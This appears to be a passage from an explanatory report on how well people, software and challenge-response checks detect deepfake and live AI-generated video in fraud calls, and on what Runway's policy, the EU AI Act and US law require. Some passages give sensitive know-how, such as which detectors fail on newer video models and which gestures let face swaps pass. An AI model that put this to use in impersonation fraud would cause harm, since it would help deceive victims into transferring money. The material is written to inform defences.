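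The reviewers were much better at separating Runway's clips from real ones than the participants in Runway's own test. The two groups correctly identified similar shares of Runway's clips as generated, 59.7 per cent and 56.1 per cent, but the reviewers mistook only 22.8 per cent of real clips for generated ones, compared with 42 per cent in Runway's test. The reviewers had training, could replay each clip and could look at 16 of its frames side by side. Crisis scenes may also be harder to generate than stock footage.

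*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports better results again. Its 195 participants each judged four clips of well-known people, two real and two fake, and were right 76 per cent of the time.

| Test | People | Fake clips called fake | Real clips called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 14 points |
| Shykula and colleagues, new clips | about 118 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 points |
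| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 38 points |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 21% | 51 points |

The last column measures skill better than the third, because a person who calls every clip fake will catch every fake. Some of Liang and colleagues' reviewers tended to call clips fake and others tended to call them real, with individual reviewers recognising from 18.8 to 87.5 per cent of the generated clips. The four tests used different clips, so the table can't be used to rank the groups of people.

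In a larger study from the University of Florida (2026), people judged videos of faces correctly about two-thirds of the time, while the software tested did no better than chance. About 1,900 people watched 70 short videos of someone discussing a topic, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*.

For a criminal who uses recordings, the most convincing clips matter more than the average. Liang and colleagues found 633 generated clips, about 4 per cent of the total, that five reviewers in a row had taken for real. Someone preparing a fake meeting could make many versions and keep one of this quality, whereas a live impersonator has to accept whatever the model produces.

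### Familiarity, warnings and picture quality

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found that 24 participants accepted fakes of well-known celebrities more often than fakes of lesser-known ones. Researchers told the participants whose face they were about to see and asked whether the speaker was really that person.

That is a small sample, and knowing a celebrity's face is different from knowing how a colleague or a daughter talks. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) mentions an earlier study in which familiarity also had a significant effect on people's judgments. In the Arup theft, the employee recognised the colleagues on screen and made the transfers, which fits the idea that a known face can reassure people.

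PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study of 1,093 UK residents by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, who asked people to find one deepfake among five videos. As the headline indicates, participants struggled even after the researchers told them that at least one video was altered.

A warning can also make people suspicious of real material as well as fakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), which used still pictures, found that advice on spotting fakes led people to call more images fake, including real ones.

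Practice seems to be somewhat more useful when people are told the correct answers. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) tested 110 people on 40 clips with sound from an older deepfake collection. Their accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent after feedback, a gain of about two clips in 40. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to those particular clips, and a person on a real call doesn't get feedback in time to act on it.

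People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were less accurate on deepfakes than on real clips, but their average confidence was almost the same for both (3.56 and 3.57).

There is less evidence about compression, which removes detail from nearly every video call. Blurry, dark or grainy clips are generally harder to judge, so a poor connection probably helps an impersonator by hiding faults or by making them look like connection problems. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) showed people a real recording with reduced visual clarity. That part of the study tests whether poor picture quality changes how people perceive a real video, but not whether it makes a fake one harder to detect.

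### Live conversations

Few experiments have tested whether people can recognise faked video during a live conversation. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to talk to either a real face or a faked one and measured how many noticed the fake. Such an experiment is needed to test the warnings about video-call scams.

*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) showed 2,000 people recordings of speakers in a mock video call. Some speakers appeared normally, some had retouched faces and virtual backgrounds, and others were animated avatars. Participants trusted speakers shown as avatars less, particularly when other speakers used ordinary video, but they were no more likely to suspect them of lying and no better or worse at detecting lies. Because the avatars were obviously artificial, the study did not test whether people can recognise generated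 video. It does suggest that people can feel uneasy about an artificial face without concluding that the speaker is dishonest.

*Avatar V* (2026) reports a test run by the developers of a system that generates talking avatars meant to look real. They showed annotators a generated video beside the real recording and asked which was real. In 61.1 per cent of cases, at least one of three annotators chose the generated one. This would have happened in 87.5 per cent of cases if all three had been guessing, so the annotators did better than chance. If they made their mistakes independently and the pairs were equally difficult, each annotator was right about 73 per cent of the time. The annotators had the real recording for comparison, which people on a video call do not.

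The voice may reveal that a character is fully automated more often than the face does. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested AI systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed for human even half the time. Real English conversations passed for human 87 per cent of the time. Listeners with the most experience of AI identified 78.8 per cent of voices correctly, while those with the least identified 64.2 per cent. A fraudster using face replacement avoids this weakness by speaking in person, although a disguised voice can have faults too.

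The closest thing to a live test of unsuspecting people is a demonstration by Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET. Moore used $50 software to change his face and voice, and applied for a marketing job as an invented woman named Jackie Morris. HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* reports that he passed three rounds of interviews and that two companies hired him. This is good evidence that live face replacement can go unnoticed in a long conversation with someone who has no reason to doubt it. But the demonstration had no comparison group, and Moore has 22 years' experience in crime prevention and research. The interviewers also had no real Jackie Morris to compare with the face on screen.

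Other interviewers have noticed signs of fake video. Jason Rebholz, who was recruiting for an AI security company, became suspicious when an applicant took 30 to 45 seconds to turn on the camera. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) reports that the applicant then appeared against a virtual background and that their face looked "very soft". In Fortune (2025), a recruiter named Liporazzi described asking a candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt a face filter, after which the candidate left the call. Liporazzi had recently read about a similar case and doubted that she would have noticed the signs otherwise.

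These cases can't show how often people notice a deepfake, because an interviewer who is fooled doesn't know there is anything to report. But they suggest that the context of a call can matter as much as the picture, since Rebholz started to suspect a deepfake before the face appeared.

Delay is another possible clue. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), researchers recorded 108 live sessions, 72 of them with real-time face swaps, and asked users to perform random gestures. Given one fake session and one real one, software would have identified the fake in about 73 per cent of cases from how long the gestures took. A person without a timer might do worse. The two-second pause before Runway Characters replies is easier to notice, but anyone used to video calls could blame it on the connection.

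### Why a call may be easier or harder to judge

Tests with recorded clips may in some ways overstate the danger of generated video in live calls. A call lasts longer than a five-second clip, so the target has more time to notice the face slip or drift. The target can also test the caller by asking a question or asking them to move.

Asking questions may help less than it seems to. Jones, a cognitive scientist at UC San Diego, studied text-based Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a person from an AI system. People who only read transcripts of earlier conversations did about as well as people who asked the questions themselves. In another study, reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took GPT-4.5, a now outdated model, for the human in 73 per cent of live text chats when it was told to adopt a persona.

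The two experiments are a reason not to rely on ordinary conversation to detect a fake, although neither involved video, where an unusual movement can expose a fault that a text conversation would not. Conversation is even less likely to work against face replacement, because a real person is answering. A private question can still expose the impostor, unless they have learned the answer.

Other differences suggest that the tests understate the danger. Participants know to look for fakes, and about half of the clips in most of these experiments are fake, whereas a target on a call is thinking about the job interview or the payment. Participants can also take their time and lose nothing by saying "fake", while an employee has to accuse someone who appears to be their boss.

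Even an expert can hesitate to act on a suspicion. According to CX Today's *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk*, Rebholz was 95 per cent sure that the applicant was a deepfake but carried on with the interview, asking himself, "What if I'm wrong?" An experiment would have scored him as correct, but in a payment scam the same politeness could have cost his company a lot of money.

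### How often a suspicion would be right

Half of the clips in a typical experiment are fake, but only a tiny share of real calls are. This changes what a suspicion is worth. Suppose people on calls performed as they did on Shykula and colleagues' new clips, suspecting 52.6 per cent of fakes and 24 per cent of real people. The chance that a suspicion is correct is then:

P(fake | suspicion) = 0.526 × f / (0.526 × f + 0.24 × (1 − f))

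where f is the share of calls that are fake. The table works this out for 10,000 calls.

| Share of calls that are fake | Fake calls suspected | Real calls suspected | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 2,398 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 53 | 2,376 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 526 | 2,160 | 19.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 2,630 | 1,200 | 68.7% |

If one call in 100 is fake, about 98 out of 100 calls that people suspect of being fake are real. When people notice nothing wrong, the chance that a call is fake falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

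In ordinary calls, nobody has asked people to look for fakes, so they don't suspect a quarter of their callers. If one call in 100 were fake, and people suspected only 1 per cent of real callers and 20 per cent of fake ones (both invented figures), about 17 per cent of their suspicions would be right and they would miss four fakes out of five.

The target can learn more from the reason for the call than from the face. Fakes are rare among all video calls but probably much more common among unexpected ones in which the caller demands a secret, urgent transfer, so the lower rows of the table may be more accurate for those calls. A suspicion with a 2 per cent chance of being right is a good reason to ring the chief executive back on a known number before sending millions, though it is a poor reason to reject a job applicant.

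## Tests of defences, and the rules that apply

People who can't tell by looking whether a caller is real can use detection software, ask the caller to do something unexpected, check the video for a hidden watermark, or hang up and ring the person back. Researchers have tested detection software mostly on recordings, and unexpected requests only in small trials. There is less formal research on ringing back, but it may still be the best protection against payment fraud.

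### Automated detectors

A detector gives each video a score for how likely it is to be fake. Developers train it on clips they know to be real or fake to spot small irregularities, such as flicker or a faint edge around a swapped face. Some detectors score single frames and average the results, while others analyse how the picture changes over time.

The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the percentage chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100, and guessing gives 50.

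Shykula and colleagues, whose volunteers missed nearly half of the newest fakes, ran nine published detectors on the same collection. The detectors were all trained on a 2019 set of manipulated faces. The table gives five of the results. The last column is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags.

| Detector | AUROC, face swaps and talking faces | AUROC, seven new video models | Error rate, new models |
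|---|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 | 35.9% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6 | 63.5 | 40.7% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 | 41.0% |
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 | 49.9% |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 | 55.7% |

DFD-FCG had the highest score on the familiar kinds of fake but was no better than guessing on the new ones. A company that chose a detector by its score on an older test could easily buy one that fails on newer fakes.

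The scores behind these averages also vary widely between video models. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text, but 26.7 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. A score that far below 50 means the detector usually rated the generated clips as more genuine than the real ones.

Training a detector on newer fakes can help a lot, but it doesn't reliably make the detector better. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one recent model, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6 to 95.6, but its score on image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3 fell from 86.5 to 67.0. Training it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average score across all the models.

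Software can still catch some fakes that people can't. The volunteers were no more suspicious of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips than of real ones, but three of the detectors scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on the LTX clips.

False alarms are as serious a problem for software as for people. At the setting in the table, GenD-PE would flag 36 per cent of real callers as fake. If one call in 100 were fake, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A company could set the detector to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more fakes.

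All of these clips were recordings. The closest test to one on live video is in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which includes clips from CausVid, the streaming model trained with a method similar to Runway's. Three general-purpose video classifiers scored between 29.0 and 35.4 on CausVid, their worst results on any of the 11 models compared. They scored between 59 and 70 on Gen-2 and Gen-3, two of Runway's older clip models. The classifiers picked up some difference between CausVid's clips and real ones, but tended to get the two the wrong way round. Detectors built to spot generated video might do better.

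A newer method, *VAE Rhythm* (2026), looks for traces that a video model's decoder leaves over time. It supplements existing detectors, and on Shykula and colleagues' clips it helped the weaker ones most. Live models also need a decoder, so they may leave similar traces. However, the method relies on the decoders of four open models, and Apple's FastFrames shows that developers may replace the decoder to make a model respond faster.

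Speed is less of an obstacle than accuracy. The system in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* analysed about 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and 95 per cent of frames took less than 40 milliseconds each. Another concern is that video compression may remove some of the irregularities that a detector needs.

Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, propose detecting fakes in live calls by estimating where the face on screen is looking and comparing that with what the caller's own screen is showing. A real person's eyes tend to follow what is in front of them. Recordings don't offer this evidence. The idea could also apply to a fully generated character, which has no screen to look at, but they designed the method for fakes with a human operator.

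### Challenges during the call

A challenge is an unexpected request, such as asking the caller to turn their head. A recording can't respond, so even a simple request might have exposed the fake meeting at Arup if the employee had felt able to make one.

A live face swap copies the performer's movements, so checking that the caller moved as asked is not enough. A better system asks for movements that bring out faults in the picture and uses a detector to look for them.

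Researchers at Brno University of Technology tested this approach in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 with a live face swap. The swaps used 24 borrowed identities in all. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions, usually six. The detector had not been trained on fakes from either of the two face-swap programs.

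While the volunteers held still, the detector's AUROC was 87.8. Averaged over all the actions that followed, it rose to 98.8. The results for each type of action were less clear:

| Action | AUROC, first program | AUROC, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Changing expression | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Covering part of the face | 88.2 | 84.0 |
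| Two actions at once | 93.2 | 86.7 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance in a study of six people. The clearest was with the second program, whose fakes were harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they held still. Recruiters who ask candidates to wave a hand in front of their face therefore can't take a clean result as proof that the candidate is real. Making a random series of requests is safer than relying on one test.

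The complete system, which also required callers to finish each action in time, caught 70 of the 72 fakes but rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. At those rates, about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct if one call in 100 were fake, and about half if one in ten were. That could be acceptable for a bank checking new customers, who can prove their identity another way if rejected, but it would be irritating in everyday meetings, where one honest caller in nine would fail.

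These rates are only rough estimates. All six volunteers came from the same broad ethnic group and sat in good light in front of a 720p camera. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were.

Callers using the two face-swap programs took a median of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds to complete each action, while genuine callers took 3.1. Some of the extra time came from the software that produced and delivered the fake, so the delay will probably become a weaker clue as live video gets faster.

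Another type of challenge changes the colour or brightness of the caller's screen and checks whether the light on their face changes to match. The Brno researchers did not test this type. They tested only face swaps, so their results may not hold for fully generated characters, where the model has no performer to copy and would have to generate the requested movement itself. The woman in Runway's March demonstration carried out typed directions, so a similar model may be able to turn a character's head on request.

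### Provenance records and watermarks

Software can look for a mark that the video's maker added on purpose, instead of looking for faults. A provenance record is signed data attached to a video that states where the video came from and how it was made. The signature lets software check whether anyone has changed the record. A watermark, in this sense, is a pattern in the picture that software can read but viewers can't see.

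AI companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice must add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to generated video, and generally offer a free tool for detecting them, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, explains that two layers are needed because the European Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the law's standards.

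Provenance records are difficult to use in live calls. A video-call program normally compresses the camera's pictures and sends them as a stream, which doesn't carry a record attached to a file unless the call service supports it. A watermark is sent as part of the picture, but compression may damage it. There is little public evidence about how well either method survives an ordinary video call.

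A live system also has very little time to add a watermark. Even at its fastest on four H100s, Runway Characters finishes each group of four frames only about 15 milliseconds ahead of schedule. The watermark would have to fit into that time, unless Runway added it on a separate processor.

Livestreams may be easier to protect than calls, because the broadcaster and the platform can agree on a system in advance. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a design for livestreaming platforms that combines C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, with a security chip. Such a system could help viewers confirm that a broadcast comes from a particular organisation, but it would do less for someone who receives a call from a stranger.

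A mark is good evidence that a video is generated, but the lack of one is almost no evidence either way. Most webcams add no provenance record, so nearly all genuine calls arrive without one. A company could instead sign the video from its executives' cameras and treat unsigned calls as unverified, but this would work only if all its cameras and call software supported signing.

### Call-backs and second approvers

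The simplest defence is for an employee who receives an unusual payment request to end the call and ring the supposed sender on a number the company already has. Faster or more realistic video doesn't weaken this check, because the employee doesn't have to judge the picture. Many firms also require a second person to approve large payments.

The evidence for call-backs comes from cases rather than experiments. In both the Arup theft and the fake meeting with Singapore's prime minister, the victims uncovered the fraud by contacting the real office or official, but only after sending the money. Making contact before the transfer would probably have prevented the loss. These cases can't show how often call-backs succeed, since a fraud stopped by a call-back rarely makes the news.

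A phone check works only if the employee places the call, and does so through a different channel from the one that carried the request. In the Fideuram theft, the confirmation the chairman received by phone came from the criminals. The Hong Kong manager who followed instructions from a supervisor's hijacked WhatsApp account could not have checked them by replying to the same account.

A second approver adds protection only if they check the request independently. At Fideuram, the finance department was involved in the transfer, but this did not prevent the theft. If the second person relies on the first person's account of a convincing call, the same deception can fool both.

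A fixed rule also makes it easier for staff to act on a doubt. Even Rebholz, who was recruiting for an AI security company, hesitated to do so. An employee who has to call back about every new bank account doesn't need to accuse anyone. If a company makes 40 payments to new accounts a month and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take less than seven hours of staff time.

Call-backs work less well when there is no trusted number to ring, as when someone is in an online romance with an invented woman or an employer is dealing with a new applicant. An employer can insist on meeting a candidate before giving them access to its network. A victim of romance fraud can also ask to meet, but has no company rule to cite if the other person keeps making excuses.

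### What Runway requires of its users

Runway last updated its rules on 6 March 2026, three days before it launched Characters. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) bans scams, impersonating any person or organisation, and using another person's image, video or voice without permission. Runway uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and block harmful material that customers upload or generate, and it can suspend customers' accounts.

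Runway sets extra rules for Characters. Customers may not base a character on the face or voice of anyone under 18, or design one for users under 18, so the rules already prohibited the bedtime-story characters that the SIGGRAPH audience asked about in July. Customers also may not create characters that give medical, legal or financial advice or imitate therapy.

The policy doesn't explain how Runway checks that a customer has permission to use a face. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the rules for its Sora video generator, required users who uploaded a picture of a real person to declare that they had that person's consent. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to the resulting videos. A declaration may deter careless users and gives the company a clear reason to close an account, but a criminal can make a false one.

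Runway's team made a character from a photograph in seconds at SIGGRAPH, so any consent check must have been very quick. However, the team may have used settings that ordinary customers don't have.

Impersonation is hard to catch with a filter for harmful content. Software can recognise nudity or gore in a frame, but a video of a man in a suit asking for a bank transfer contains nothing forbidden. It is harmful because the man shown never agreed to it. Human reviewers can't approve each reply in a live conversation either. Runway has a better chance of catching impersonation before the session starts, when it has the photograph, the voice sample and the character's instructions. Checking uploads against pictures of well-known people would help protect a prime minister, but probably not the finance director of a medium-sized company.

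The policy also gives no figures on blocked uploads or suspended accounts, so it shows what Runway forbids but not how often Runway prevents it. Outside researchers could test this by uploading photographs of consenting volunteers, without telling Runway about the consent, and counting how many it accepts.

Runway does not mention visible labels, watermarks or provenance records in the policy. European law now covers all three.

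### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places different duties on providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them for professional purposes. These duties can apply to companies outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

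Three of the duties affect live video. A provider must design an interactive system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider must also mark generated video in a machine-readable form and provide a way to detect it. A deployer must tell viewers when it shows them a deepfake.

The dates differ slightly, because lawmakers gave existing products more time to add the marks. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sets out the later deadlines:

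| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Interactive systems must identify themselves, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and newly launched systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before 2 August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detection work with other companies' |

BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from今天* reported on 2 December that both providers and deployers had to mark AI output from that day, but the deployers' duty had begun four months earlier. Runway launched Characters in March, so if it offers the product in the EU, it had until 2 December to add the marks. That later deadline did not apply to its duty to make the characters identify themselves as AI.

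The EU's legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one. According to the European Commission, a realistic video of an invented person can count if that person could plausibly exist and viewers could take the video for genuine. The made-up woman in a romance scam would therefore be a deepfake, as would a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff.

Deployers must disclose a deepfake no later than when people first see it, and in a way they can notice without special software. For live video, a notice at the start isn't enough if people may join later. According to Orrick, the label must appear under the code at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own methods meet the law.

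The European Commission allows a possible exemption from hidden marking for real-time material that people watch immediately and nobody records or passes on, such as the picture in a video game. It applies only if marking isn't technically feasible and viewers know the material is AI-generated. A generated world like GWM Worlds 2 might qualify while someone plays in it, but a character in a recorded Zoom meeting would not.

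Companies that only transmit other people's videos are not deployers. On that reasoning, a video-call service has no duty under Article 50 to look for a watermark or warn the person on the other end. The Commission encourages but does not require such companies to preserve marks and help people detect them.

Article 50 also doesn't require a provider's detection tool to warn people automatically. For this purpose, the Commission treats a viewer's "first exposure" as the moment they decide to check where a video came from, and someone who doesn't suspect the caller will never check.

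People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose it, but the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional. A gang that lives off romance scams could therefore be a deployer with a legal duty to label its fakes. In theory, it could be fined up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it counted as a business and that sum was higher. But a gang already risking prison for fraud has little reason to comply, since labelling its fakes would ruin the scam.

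The duties on providers are more promising, because authorities can identify the companies and fine them. A commercial character that announced itself as AI at the start of every call would be much less useful to a fraudster. A watermark that survived could also help the police identify which service produced a fake. The law applies to open-source systems too, but enforcing it against copies already on people's computers would be much harder.

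### American law

In the United States, the most direct law against a fraudulent video call is the federal wire fraud statute, which is much older than deepfakes. It criminalizes using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception, whether the criminal uses a generated face or a plain email.

A Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since April 2024, also prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers. It covers a fake finance director, but as adopted in 2024 it did not cover a fake relative or romantic partner.

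States have added their own rules. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised use, and can apply to companies whose tools exist mainly to imitate particular people. California's AI Transparency Act, passed the same year, is closer to Article 50. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. In 2025 California postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026, the date Article 50 took effect.

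The California and EU laws depend on providers adding marks and on somebody checking for them. Enforcing the wire fraud statute requires investigators to find the caller, who may be in another country. None of these laws is likely to stop a transfer while the victim is still on the call.
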